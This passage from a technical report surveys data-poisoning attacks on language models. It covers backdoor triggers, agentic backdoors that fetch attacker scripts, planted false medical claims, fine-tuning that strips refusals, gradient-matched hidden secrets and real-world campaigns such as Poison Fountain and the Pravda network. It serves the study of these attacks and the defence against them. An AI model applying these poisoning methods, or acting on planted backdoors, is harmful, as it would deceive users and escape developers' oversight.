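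Overlap could matter for the file-path trigger in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, since ordinary web text presumably contains some paths with the company's name. The team's runs with less poison all used the rare string instead, so they do not show whether the path trigger needs more documents as the corpus grows.

### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Clean data sometimes helps the attacker. In one *Homeopathic Learning* experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that the text does not show. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, written without the German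 instruction and for prompts that mentioned other names or no name, the model answered in German on 72 percent of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

The likely reason is that the name and the number task always appeared together in the poisoned examples. Training could attribute the German to either, and it favoured the task, which is the more prominent feature. The ordinary lists showed the same task without the German influence, which left the name as the explanation. The researchers describe this with a simple formula for the share of the trait that the model picks up:

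L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m)).

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the formula gives 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 percent when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. Unlimited clean data would raise the result to 77 percent, or to 14 percent with 250 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples therefore sets the limit that the result approaches as matching clean data is added.

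The same reasoning may explain why agents in *SilentCall* that were trained with few clean conversations made the hidden tool call whether or not the trigger date was present. In their data, the task rarely appeared without the date.

The formula may not carry over to pretraining. It leaves out the optimiser, yet the model never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent, the simplest way of updating the weights. The formula also doesn't account for a decline that the researchers saw when a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. In pretraining, hundreds of clean batches may separate one poisoned document from the next.

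### How slowly log log n grows

Solving the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning runs for the number of poisoned examples β, given a target success rate s and a dataset of n examples, gives

β = ln( ln n / ln(0.86/s) ) / ln(1/0.86).

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on dataset size n only through ln(ln n). Squaring n doubles ln n, which adds ln 2 / ln(1/0.86), or 4.6 poisoned examples. A 50 percent success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of a thousand, 21 or 22 in a million, and 26 in a trillion. If the attack required a constant share of the dataset, it would take 17, 17,000 and 17 billion. The Llama runs stopped at 100,000 examples, so the figures for a million and a trillion are extrapolations.

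The formula for the German-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/n)^(0.9^β), gives the same double logarithm, but it predicts 80 percent success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, while the runs needed 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues set the program that searched for these formulas to choose the simplest one that included dataset size, n, so the weak dependence on n may partly result from that rule.

Their formula for pretraining, 0.0047^(0.37^β), does not contain n. It comes from the runs that resumed Pythia's training for a few hundred steps, not from the 72 models trained from scratch. It is good evidence that clean text made no difference over those short runs, but it is not evidence of what would happen if a corpus grew a thousandfold.

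### When poison has to outweigh real evidence

If an attacker wants a model to get a question wrong without using a trigger, the poisoned examples have to compete with every genuine example that bears on the answer. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N.

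If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, then, up to a constant factor, a training set of a million could tolerate about 1,000 poisoned examples and one of 20 million could tolerate 20,000. This is because a random sample of 1,000 examples, just enough to learn the task, would contain one poisoned example on average in either case. Wang and colleagues proved the rule for several simplified classification problems, with an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as add them. The rule is only a conjecture for language models.

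One of those problems is close to learning isolated facts. Each input has its own unrelated answer, so the learner can only memorise, and an attacker has to outweigh the genuine examples of that one input. If a company appears in one web document in 100,000, a corpus of a billion documents contains 10,000 genuine mentions, and a corpus twenty times as large contains 200,000. A planted opinion about the company would have to outweigh twenty times as many genuine mentions in the larger corpus, while a planted trigger would still have none to outweigh.

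Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result that a learner can defend against poisoning whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed 250 documents meets that condition, yet the backdoor attacks still succeeded in experiments. The findings are compatible because the theoretical result is about what some learner could achieve, and ordinary training is not designed to resist poison.

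Deep partition aggregation splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. If a developer divided Olmo 3's pretraining data among 501 models, 250 poisoned documents could corrupt at most 250 of them, fewer than a majority. But each model would get about 12 billion tokens, which under the Chinchilla rule suits a model with only 600 million parameters.

### Why general damage follows a power law

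Halder and colleagues studied how much poisoning raises a model's perplexity on clean text, a harm that needs no trigger, in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some of the poison was random characters, and some was text that switched from English to French. At a poison rate ε, the rise in perplexity was close to C × ε^a. The exponent a was not a whole number, although the simplest theory gives exactly 2.

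A simple example shows where the 2 comes from. A model has to learn the average of some clean numbers, which is 0, and an attacker replaces a share ε of them with the number 10. The model's estimate moves to 10ε, and its squared error is 100ε². The error is 0.01 at 1 percent poison and 0.04 at 2 percent, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. A fully trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where small changes to the model increase the loss very little.

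Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds much more generally. If the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate, and the clean model sits at the bottom of such a valley, the damage is generally proportional to ε² and cannot follow a fractional power. They call this the analyticity barrier, after "analytic", the mathematical term for a very smooth function. A measured exponent of 1.3, for example, would mean that one of these assumptions fails.

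The proposed explanation is heavy-tailed data, in which extreme examples are rare but too common to ignore. In the solvable model, the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q). With q = 2, one value in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. The learner caps the influence of any one example. A high cap preserves the useful signal in rare examples but also gives poison more influence, so the best cap depends on how much poison there is. As the poison rate falls towards zero, the best cap rises without limit, which breaks the smoothness.

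When data is plentiful, the exponent is 2 − 2/q, or 1 for q = 2. As extreme values become rarer (a larger q), the exponent returns towards 2, so a cap lowers it much only when the tails are heavy. When there are only a few examples for each parameter, the exponent is q/(q + 2), or 0.5 for q = 2, because a poisoned example can land where there is little clean data to outweigh it. Simulations of the model matched both formulas. Heavy tails can therefore produce a fractional exponent, but there may be other causes.

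Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training acts as the cap in a language model. Training quickly settles the combinations of weights that the data determines strongly. It reaches the weakly determined ones late, and poison has the most influence over those. In one model with 168 million parameters, they found signs of the heavy tail that this account requires. Putting their estimate into the simplified version of their formula gives an exponent of about 1.14.

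The exact results apply only to a linear model in which each example affects a single parameter, and extending them to language models requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues do not prove. They also warn that the law may change at very low poison rates, where a real attacker would probably operate. The theory does not cover how later fine-tuning affects the damage.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) treats bad data as shrinking the useful size of the dataset. If a random share η of yes-or-no labels is wrong, the useful size is multiplied by (1 − 2η)², so making 1 percent of labels wrong does about as much harm as losing 4 percent of the data. Halder and colleagues propose a different mechanism, but in both cases the harm depends on the share.

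### The same 250 documents in a corpus twenty times as large

Suppose an attacker gets 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens into a corpus of 12 billion tokens, and the developer later trains on 240 billion tokens that include the same 250 documents. The table compares the two corpora. The rows for general damage assume that C and a stay the same.

| | 12 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
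| Poisoned share of tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00018% |
| Gibberish backdoor | Works | Works |
| General damage if a = 0.5 | 1 | 1/4.5 |
| General damage if a = 1 | 1 | 1/20 |
| General damage if a = 1.14 | 1 | about 1/30 |
| General damage if a = 2 | 1 | 1/400 |
| Documents needed to keep the damage the same | 250 | 5,000 |

The backdoor row follows the experiments of Souly and colleagues, whose smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and largest on 260 billion. Even if the slow growth in their fine-tuning formula also applied to pretraining, the larger corpus would require only about 5 percent more poisoned documents, or 13 extra.

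The figure of 5,000 documents does not depend on the exponent, because the damage stays the same only if the poisoned share does. The assumption that C and a are constant is rough, since both rose with model size at the end of training in Halder and colleagues' runs, and a developer with more data would normally train a larger model. The damage would be tiny in any case. With C and a both equal to 1, the poison would raise perplexity by 0.0035 percent in the smaller corpus, which a developer would be very unlikely to notice.

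## Which attacker goals suit which stage

Whether an attacker should poison pretraining or fine-tuning depends largely on what they want the model to do. A model gets nearly all of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns from trillions of tokens which words, names and claims go together, including which drugs treat which diseases. Fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to respond, such as by refusing a dangerous request. The division is loose, because fine-tuning can also teach facts, and pretraining on web text full of dialogue can also teach a model how to respond.

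Later training overwrites earlier training mainly where the two overlap. The safety examples in Olmo 3's supervised set would work against a planted habit of answering harmful requests, but the set probably contains very little about any one drug, so it would do little to correct a false claim about that drug. If this account is right, an attacker should plant facts and associations in pretraining and tamper with refusals in fine-tuning. Most of the evidence supports this, although hidden commands for agents and opinions about brands fit less well.

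### Damage and gibberish

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse has poor options at both stages. In pretraining, the harm grows with the poisoned share of the data, so a few hundred pages in a large corpus would do almost nothing. In fine-tuning, the developer can compare the model with its earlier version and, if the scores drop, repeat the fine-tuning in a few days.

Making a model output gibberish when it sees a trigger is a goal much better suited to pretraining than to fine-tuning. A few hundred documents are enough, the backdoor survived clean post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, and the attacker needs to know almost nothing about the finished assistant. Wan and colleagues also ruined triggered answers by poisoning fine-tuning data, but an attacker who can write to that data could use it for more valuable goals.

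### False medical facts in pretraining data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile using 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, the Pile contains more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5 percent of its documents. Some of this text comes from moderated collections such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. About 27.4 percent of the medical concepts come from unmoderated web sources, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review by Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025).

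The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, substituted them for some of the genuine text in copies of the Pile, and trained models on those copies. According to TechSpot, they first replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the material on one of the three fields, then lowered the amount to look for the smallest that still did harm. The models were still more likely to spread medical errors when the false articles made up 0.001 percent of all training tokens.

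The team measured harm by prompting the models on medical subjects and checking the answers for false or dangerous statements. At the 0.001 percent dose, more than 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information. Clean models also make mistakes, so the increase over a clean model is a better measure of the attack. Artsi and colleagues report a 4.8 percent rise in harmful answers but do not say whether they mean percentage points. In the earlier, more heavily poisoned runs, the models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover, so testing only the targeted topics would understate the damage.

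On five standard medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones. These are mostly exam-style questions, and a model can pick the right option on an exam but still write something dangerous in a free answer. Averaging also hides a narrow attack. If a benchmark had 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and the poison turned two of those ten answers from right to wrong, the score would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

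TechSpot reports that instruction tuning and prompt changes did not repair the models. One would expect this if the clean examples rarely addressed the false claims.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which works out at 500 tokens each. Generating them would cost under 100 dollars, but that price excludes getting them into the corpus. If the articles passed Olmo 3's filters as often as ordinary pages with comments do, the attacker would have to publish about 730,000 to get 40,000 through. The estimate assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the tokens. This is plausible for a false claim that competes with genuine text, but the published accounts of the study do not describe a test of it.

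According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the study's senior researcher works, the team hid fabricated articles in parts of a page's code that visitors do not see, and suggested that an attacker could time the posting to match a known crawl. One fabrication was a study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic. But the training experiments used an edited copy of the dataset, so they do not show how much hidden text would survive extraction and filtering.

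As a defence, the team proposed a program that checks the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as one between a drug and the disease it treats. The program looks up the medical terms in an answer and flags the answer if its claims don't match the links. It caught 91.9 percent of harmful content, and about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful. Nobody has to find the poisoned documents to use it, and NYU Langone says it runs on consumer hardware. But it can only check claims that the graph covers, so it might well flag a treatment that is too new to be listed. It would probably also miss an answer that is misleading only in its emphasis.

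An attacker who spreads false medical claims adds to a large existing supply. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) reports that a substantial share of the relevant documents in some open pretraining corpora support debunked treatments. In Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Olmo project, 17 percent of the documents relevant to the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective against measles contradicted it, mostly through personal anecdotes. Among instruction-tuned models with open training data, those whose corpora had more support for false claims seemed more likely to repeat them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that planted falsehoods and sincere errors affect a model in much the same way.

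### Harmful medical advice through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can produce much larger changes in medical advice, but the attacker has to poison a large part of the dataset. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on real patient notes paired with harmful recommendations. GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 99.5 percent of cases after fine-tuning on clean answers and in 20.4 percent after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. Its rate of suggesting dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5 to 60.2 percent.

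The attack used no trigger, so every clean example of the same task counteracted it. The harm grew steadily with the poisoned share of the data, and for unnecessary CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about 75 percent of the examples were poisoned. A supplier who provided the whole set could poison that much of it, but one dishonest annotator among a hundred could not come close.

On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, GPT-4o scored 69.9 percent after training on the anti-vaccine answers and 73.6 percent after training on clean ones. The standard error is about 0.7 points on each score, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the result a little when they conclude that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on medical benchmarks. But a developer would see the gap only by training a clean copy for comparison.

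### Opinions, refusals and commands

Attackers seem to plant slanted preferences more reliably in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, clean fine-tuning removed most of a planted brand preference from the larger models, but the 2024 study found a lasting bias. Bowen and colleagues taught several GPT models a political slant using at most 100 biased answers among 5,000 examples, and there was no later training to weaken it.

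Making a model stop refusing when a trigger appears is the goal that most clearly suits fine-tuning. The attempt to do it through pretraining failed, whereas Souly and colleagues managed it with a few dozen fine-tuning examples. A base model has no refusals to undo, so an attacker at that stage is trying to plant an exception to a rule the model hasn't learned yet. The developer then teaches the rule with thousands of examples that contain no exception. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also weaken a chat model's refusals, so some attackers don't need poison. This would help a customer of a fine-tuning service, who is changing only his own copy of the model.

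Attackers can make an agent take harmful actions by poisoning either stage, which the simple division between knowledge and manner of response would not predict. The pretraining attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* worked best when the poison stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, so the model could learn the action as a piece of knowledge. The same approach might conceivably help with refusals, since the failed attempt to target them used only imitation dialogues.

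### A behaviour that never appears in the data

A backdoor's poisoned examples normally contain the planted behaviour, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt even though neither appeared in the training data. They intended the method as a defence for dataset owners, who could add the poisoned texts before publishing a dataset, then test whether a company's model had learned the secret and so must have trained on the data.

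The method relies on the way training changes a model. Each text nudges the weights in some direction, called its gradient. The researchers calculated the direction that training on the secret itself would produce, g_secret, and then looked for a different text whose own direction, g_poison, was as close to it as possible. They measured closeness by

cos(g_secret, g_poison),

which is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. A model that trains on enough of these texts moves towards knowing the secret without ever seeing it.

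Finding such texts is hard because tokens come from a fixed list, so a program cannot change one slightly and check whether the match improves. Bouaziz and colleagues temporarily replaced each token with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, adjusted the weights gradually, and then picked actual tokens. The calculation also requires a trained model, so they first trained a clean one.

They then trained new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens. Each secret prompt was a string of random tokens, and the response was one to ten more random tokens. To test a model, they checked whether the right response tokens were among its 20 most probable continuations. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a given token would be among them by chance about once in 2,500 tries.

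When poison made up 0.003 percent of the tokens (about 150,000) used to train the 360-million-parameter model, a clean model had about a 10⁻¹⁴ probability of matching the results by chance. For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the probability was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Poisoned and clean models did about equally well on ordinary benchmarks. Larger models learned the secrets more easily, and inserting the secret directly into the data worked even better.

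These probabilities are strong evidence that the model trained on the data, but weaker evidence of how useful the method would be to an attacker. A token can be among the 20 most likely without the model writing it, although the team did show a model that wrote out its secret in full. The responses were also only a few random tokens long, far simpler than a false medical claim or a working command. The team left open whether the secrets would survive post-training.

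The attacker must also know which tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the developer will use. Knowing the model's exact size matters less, since poison made with the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on the smallest model than poison made with a model of that size. The bigger practical obstacle is that the poisoned texts look incoherent. A standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality, so filters like those in the Olmo 3 pipeline would probably remove them.

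### What the attacker has to know in advance

Attackers who poison fine-tuning data can often ignore the chat format, because the developer's software applies it to every example. Attackers who poison pretraining data can't rely on this. The Olmo models in the 2024 study marked speakers with reserved tokens, and plain text on a web page would not turn into those tokens even if the attacker knew the format. Imitating other models' formats was still enough to make the models produce gibberish. Poison written as plain prose avoids the problem, as do false facts, which don't need dialogue.

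A model's refusal policy is harder to work around by poisoning pretraining data than by poisoning fine-tuning data. An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data can often test in advance which questions the model refuses, because the model or a closely related one may already be available. Someone who posts text for a future pretraining run has to guess what the model will refuse.

Text planted on the web also has to wait for a crawl, the pretraining run and everything after it. Poison added in post-training reaches users sooner, since that stage took about nine of the 56 days needed to build Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. Pretraining therefore suits a false claim about a drug better than one about next month's election, which would be out of date before the model was released. The delay matters less for hidden commands. The command in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* fetches a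 script from the attacker's own server, so the attacker can decide what the script does long after the model is in use. However, the attacker has to keep control of that server throughout, and anyone who shuts it down disables the attack.

Pretraining poison can reach many models at once. Common Crawl supplies all of the documents in FineWeb and DCLM and 97 percent of those available in Dolma 3, so one planted page could end up in the training data of several unrelated developers. An annotator usually reaches one developer's models, and a customer of a fine-tuning service reaches only their own, though poison in a popular public dataset can spread further. Wide reach suits an attacker who wants to promote a product or a false belief. It suits an attacker with a single victim less well, unless the trigger is specific to that victim, as with a backdoor that responds to file paths containing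 a particular company's name.

### The six goals at both stages

In the table, "shown weakly" means that results conflict between studies or that researchers measured the effect only in base models. "Untested" means that researchers do not appear to have tried the goal as an attack at that stage.

| Goal | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model worse in general | Shown weakly: base models only, at high poison rates | Untested |
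| Gibberish or ruined answers on a trigger | Shown: lasted through clean post-training | Shown: worked best with poison spread over many tasks |
| False facts or harmful advice, no trigger | Shown: a modest rise in medical errors at 0.001% of tokens | Shown: a large effect, but with a large poisoned share |
| Slanted preferences, no trigger | Shown weakly: strong in base models, with conflicting results after fine-tuning | Shown: at most 100 of 5,000 examples |
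| Undo refusals on a trigger | Failed: no measurable rise in unsafe answers | Shown: a few dozen examples |
| Harmful action by an agent | Shown: in models of up to 4 billion parameters, mostly at 0.1% of tokens | Shown: often with about 1,000 examples |

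## Poisoning attempts outside the laboratory

Some people have openly tried to poison training data, but it is hard to show that their text reached a training corpus, and harder still to show that it changed a model. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so one that repeats a planted falsehood may have found it in a search rather than learned it in training.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which launched around the start of January 2026, invites website owners to feed faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. Participating sites pass the crawlers' requests to a central service, which replies with freshly generated code and text containing deliberate mistakes. The project's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The claim that its members work for major American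 AI companies comes from one anonymous source, who spoke to the news site The Register.

On Reddit, the project looks more like one developer with an audience. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer wrote 53.6 percent of the posts in its forum. From February to June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, none of which required site owners to do anything. About 40 percent of the threads contained a claim that the poison works, and 16 percent contained doubts.

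The researchers found 14 documents from the service that Common Crawl had stored in the first half of 2026. The true number may be higher, because participating sites serve the poison from their own addresses, and the researchers could check only addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. If the 14 documents passed FineWeb's filters at the rate measured for the service's text, about two would end up in a corpus like FineWeb. Code corpora come largely from public repositories, and a separate tool already uploads the service's code to GitHub. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that code model developers have collected.

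The 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues all taught the same response to the same trigger. The mistakes in these 14 Poison Fountain documents differ from one document to the next, so the two counts aren't comparable. One program had two branches swapped, and one sports report named a baseball team that doesn't exist. Errors this varied would mostly make a model slightly worse in general, and that harm depends on the poisoned share of the data. Even thousands of such documents would be a tiny share of a modern corpus. No published test shows any effect of Poison Fountain on a model.

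### Artists and crawler traps

Poisoning text is a small part of the protest against AI. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that described some action against AI, 151 of which concerned data poisoning of this kind. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, a third of the actions involved image cloaking, in which artists subtly alter their pictures before posting them.

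The best-known cloaking tools are Glaze and Nightshade, and people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen prompt. Later work found that such protection weakens when developers adapt their training or simply enlarge the pictures before training. The downloads are good evidence that many people tried to poison image models, but they don't show whether any commercial model learned from the altered pictures.

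Crawler traps have a different aim. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, sends unwanted crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages to waste their computing power (Schneier, 2025, *AI Data Poisoning*). Zhang and colleagues ran a similar trap, Iocaine, on their own machine. Each page their crawler requested led to more than four new addresses, so the crawl would have continued until the crawler reached its own limit. On an ordinary site of the same design, the crawler ran out of new addresses after 395 requests.

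The traps put far more text into Common Crawl than Poison Fountain did, supplying 550 of the 564 documents that Zhang and colleagues verified. One page from the Nepenthes trap also reached FineWeb, the clearest case of protest text in a finished corpus. Nepenthes was built mainly to waste crawlers' time, and a single page of nonsense in a corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens would have no measurable effect.

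### Planted text that chatbots found by searching

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed AI-generated answers claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the claim partly to a Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to repeat, and partly to the software combining its sources badly. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same group has 46,000 followers.

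The hoax worked, probably without changing any model. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from companies such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. The false claim appeared in summaries of search results, so if the posts disappeared from those results, the claim should disappear from the summaries too.

The speed at which a false claim reaches chatbots is another clue to whether it came through training data. A reporter spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. No developer could have collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model in a day, since pretraining alone took 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model. The security writer Bruce Schneier nevertheless presents the episode as training-data poisoning in *Poisoning AI Training Data*.

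A tester could usually tell whether planted text reached a model through training or through search by asking it the same question with search switched off. If the model still repeats a claim that appears only in the planted text, training is the likely cause. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to show this, because models also make things up.

Search can have a large effect on a model's answers without further training. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models articles from different countries' state media, without changing the models' weights, and asked them about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles the models were given, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

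### The Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Part of the evidence is that few people read the sites. The Decoder, a news site, reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This is suggestive, but unsuccessful propaganda would also have few readers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, add that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly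 to justify their budgets.

A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the falsehoods 33 percent of the time. Its report described an effort to infiltrate chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning the pages they find by searching. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes that phrase, although its headline refers to training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy also states that the articles enter the training data of major chatbots, but a test of chatbots with access to search can't show that, because they may have found the articles by searching.

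Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure than NewsGuard. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four cited a Pravda site, but only four of those did so to support the claim. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for wording questions to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

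Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was a "data void", a topic on which reliable sources are scarce, rather than grooming. But the two explanations are compatible, because an organisation that wants to influence chatbots would benefit from publishing where nobody else does. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids.

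The study suggests that the problem was small in April 2025, but it is weaker evidence that nobody was trying to cause it. It used only 13 questions, so the 416 answers are far from independent. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot. Gemini's errors may have come from its training, uncited sources or guesswork, and the study doesn't show which.

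There is little evidence that the network reached a finished training corpus. DFRLab, for example, could not get Llama 3.1 to reproduce text from a Russian propaganda site. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the network's sites from their training data as a precaution. This takes little work once the addresses are known, but it doesn't remove copies of the articles on other sites.

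### State media in training data

The best evidence that a government's text has changed models concerns ordinary state media written for human readers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a large set of Chinese state-scripted and state-approved articles with CulturaX, an open training corpus. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the search term. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of such sites would have missed most of them.

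The researchers tested whether commercial models had trained on the same material by giving the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. Messing, a co-author of the paper, later found that newer models complete them at substantially higher rates.

They then continued pretraining Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these articles and finished with ordinary English post-training. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected for two identical models. Training on other Chinese text also raised this figure, but by less. The experiment probably overstates the effect the articles would have in a full corpus, because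 Llama 2 had seen little Chinese and the articles came in a concentrated dose near the end of training.

The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Human judges found answers to Chinese prompts more favourable to China than answers to English ones in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Chinese text that the state did not influence might produce some of that difference. A comparison of 37 countries found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues argue that state influence best explains their results taken together, though they consider no single result decisive.

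They also believe that the influence so far has been unintentional, so it does not count as an attack. Unlike someone posting comments, a state can censor competing text as well as add its own. Publishers who block crawlers may increase this advantage. Li, Haider and colleagues found that, among FineWeb's English pages from state-owned and state-funded media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The late jump came mostly from independent broadcasters withdrawing their pages. All state media made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, but 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages.

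The table grades each case on the evidence available by December 2026.

| Case | Attempt to affect models? | Reached a training corpus? | Changed a model through training? | Changed answers through live search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Yes, openly | 14 documents in Common Crawl; none shown in a finished corpus | Not shown | Not shown |
| Crawler traps | Mostly to waste crawlers' time | Yes, one page in FineWeb | Not shown | Not shown |
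| Cloaked images | Yes | Not shown | Only in researchers' tests | Not applicable |
| Rabies hoax | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| Pravda network | Probably, but disputed | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, occasionally |
| Chinese state media | Probably not | Yes, 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX | Yes in an experiment; probably in commercial models | Not tested in the Chinese study |

### No confirmed case in fine-tuning

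There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone poisoning a deployed language model's fine-tuning data, whether by tampering with a public dataset or by acting as an insider or contractor. No altered examples were reported in the breach at Mercor. If Poison Fountain's members do work at AI companies, some might have access to fine-tuning data, but the project's published method relies on websites.

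The nearest historical case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted offensive messages after trolls interacted with it. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) treats this as data poisoning. Tay went wrong through public conversations with users, so the case provides little evidence about whether an attacker could get examples past the checks on a modern fine-tuning set.

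### Why an absence of reports is weak evidence

Attackers design backdoors to stay hidden in ordinary testing, and *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* calls such poisoning both durable and hard to detect. How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how often a working backdoor would come to light. If p is the estimated chance that a model has one, and d is the chance that someone would have found and reported it, then the chance after hearing no report is

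p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p, the estimated probability of an attack, is 10 percent. If outsiders would find one backdoor in 20, a lack of reports lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 percent. For an attack that shows in ordinary use, such as a strong bias towards one brand, the chance of discovery, d, might be 80 percent, and a lack of reports would lower the estimate to about 2 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a lack of reports is more reassuring about crude attacks than about hidden ones.

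The known cases are also a biased sample. Protesters want publicity, and a propaganda network has to publish openly, but a criminal with a working backdoor would keep quiet. Outsiders can search Common Crawl for planted text, while commercial AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect.

There is still some reason to think that successful hidden attacks have been rare. A page aimed at live search can work within a day, while one aimed at pretraining may take many months and might never get through the filters, so many attackers would presumably choose live search. Hidden attacks may become more common as the research spreads. Souly and colleagues published their result in October 2025, so text that anyone planted in response may only now be reaching newly released models.

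## How NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS classify poisoning by stage

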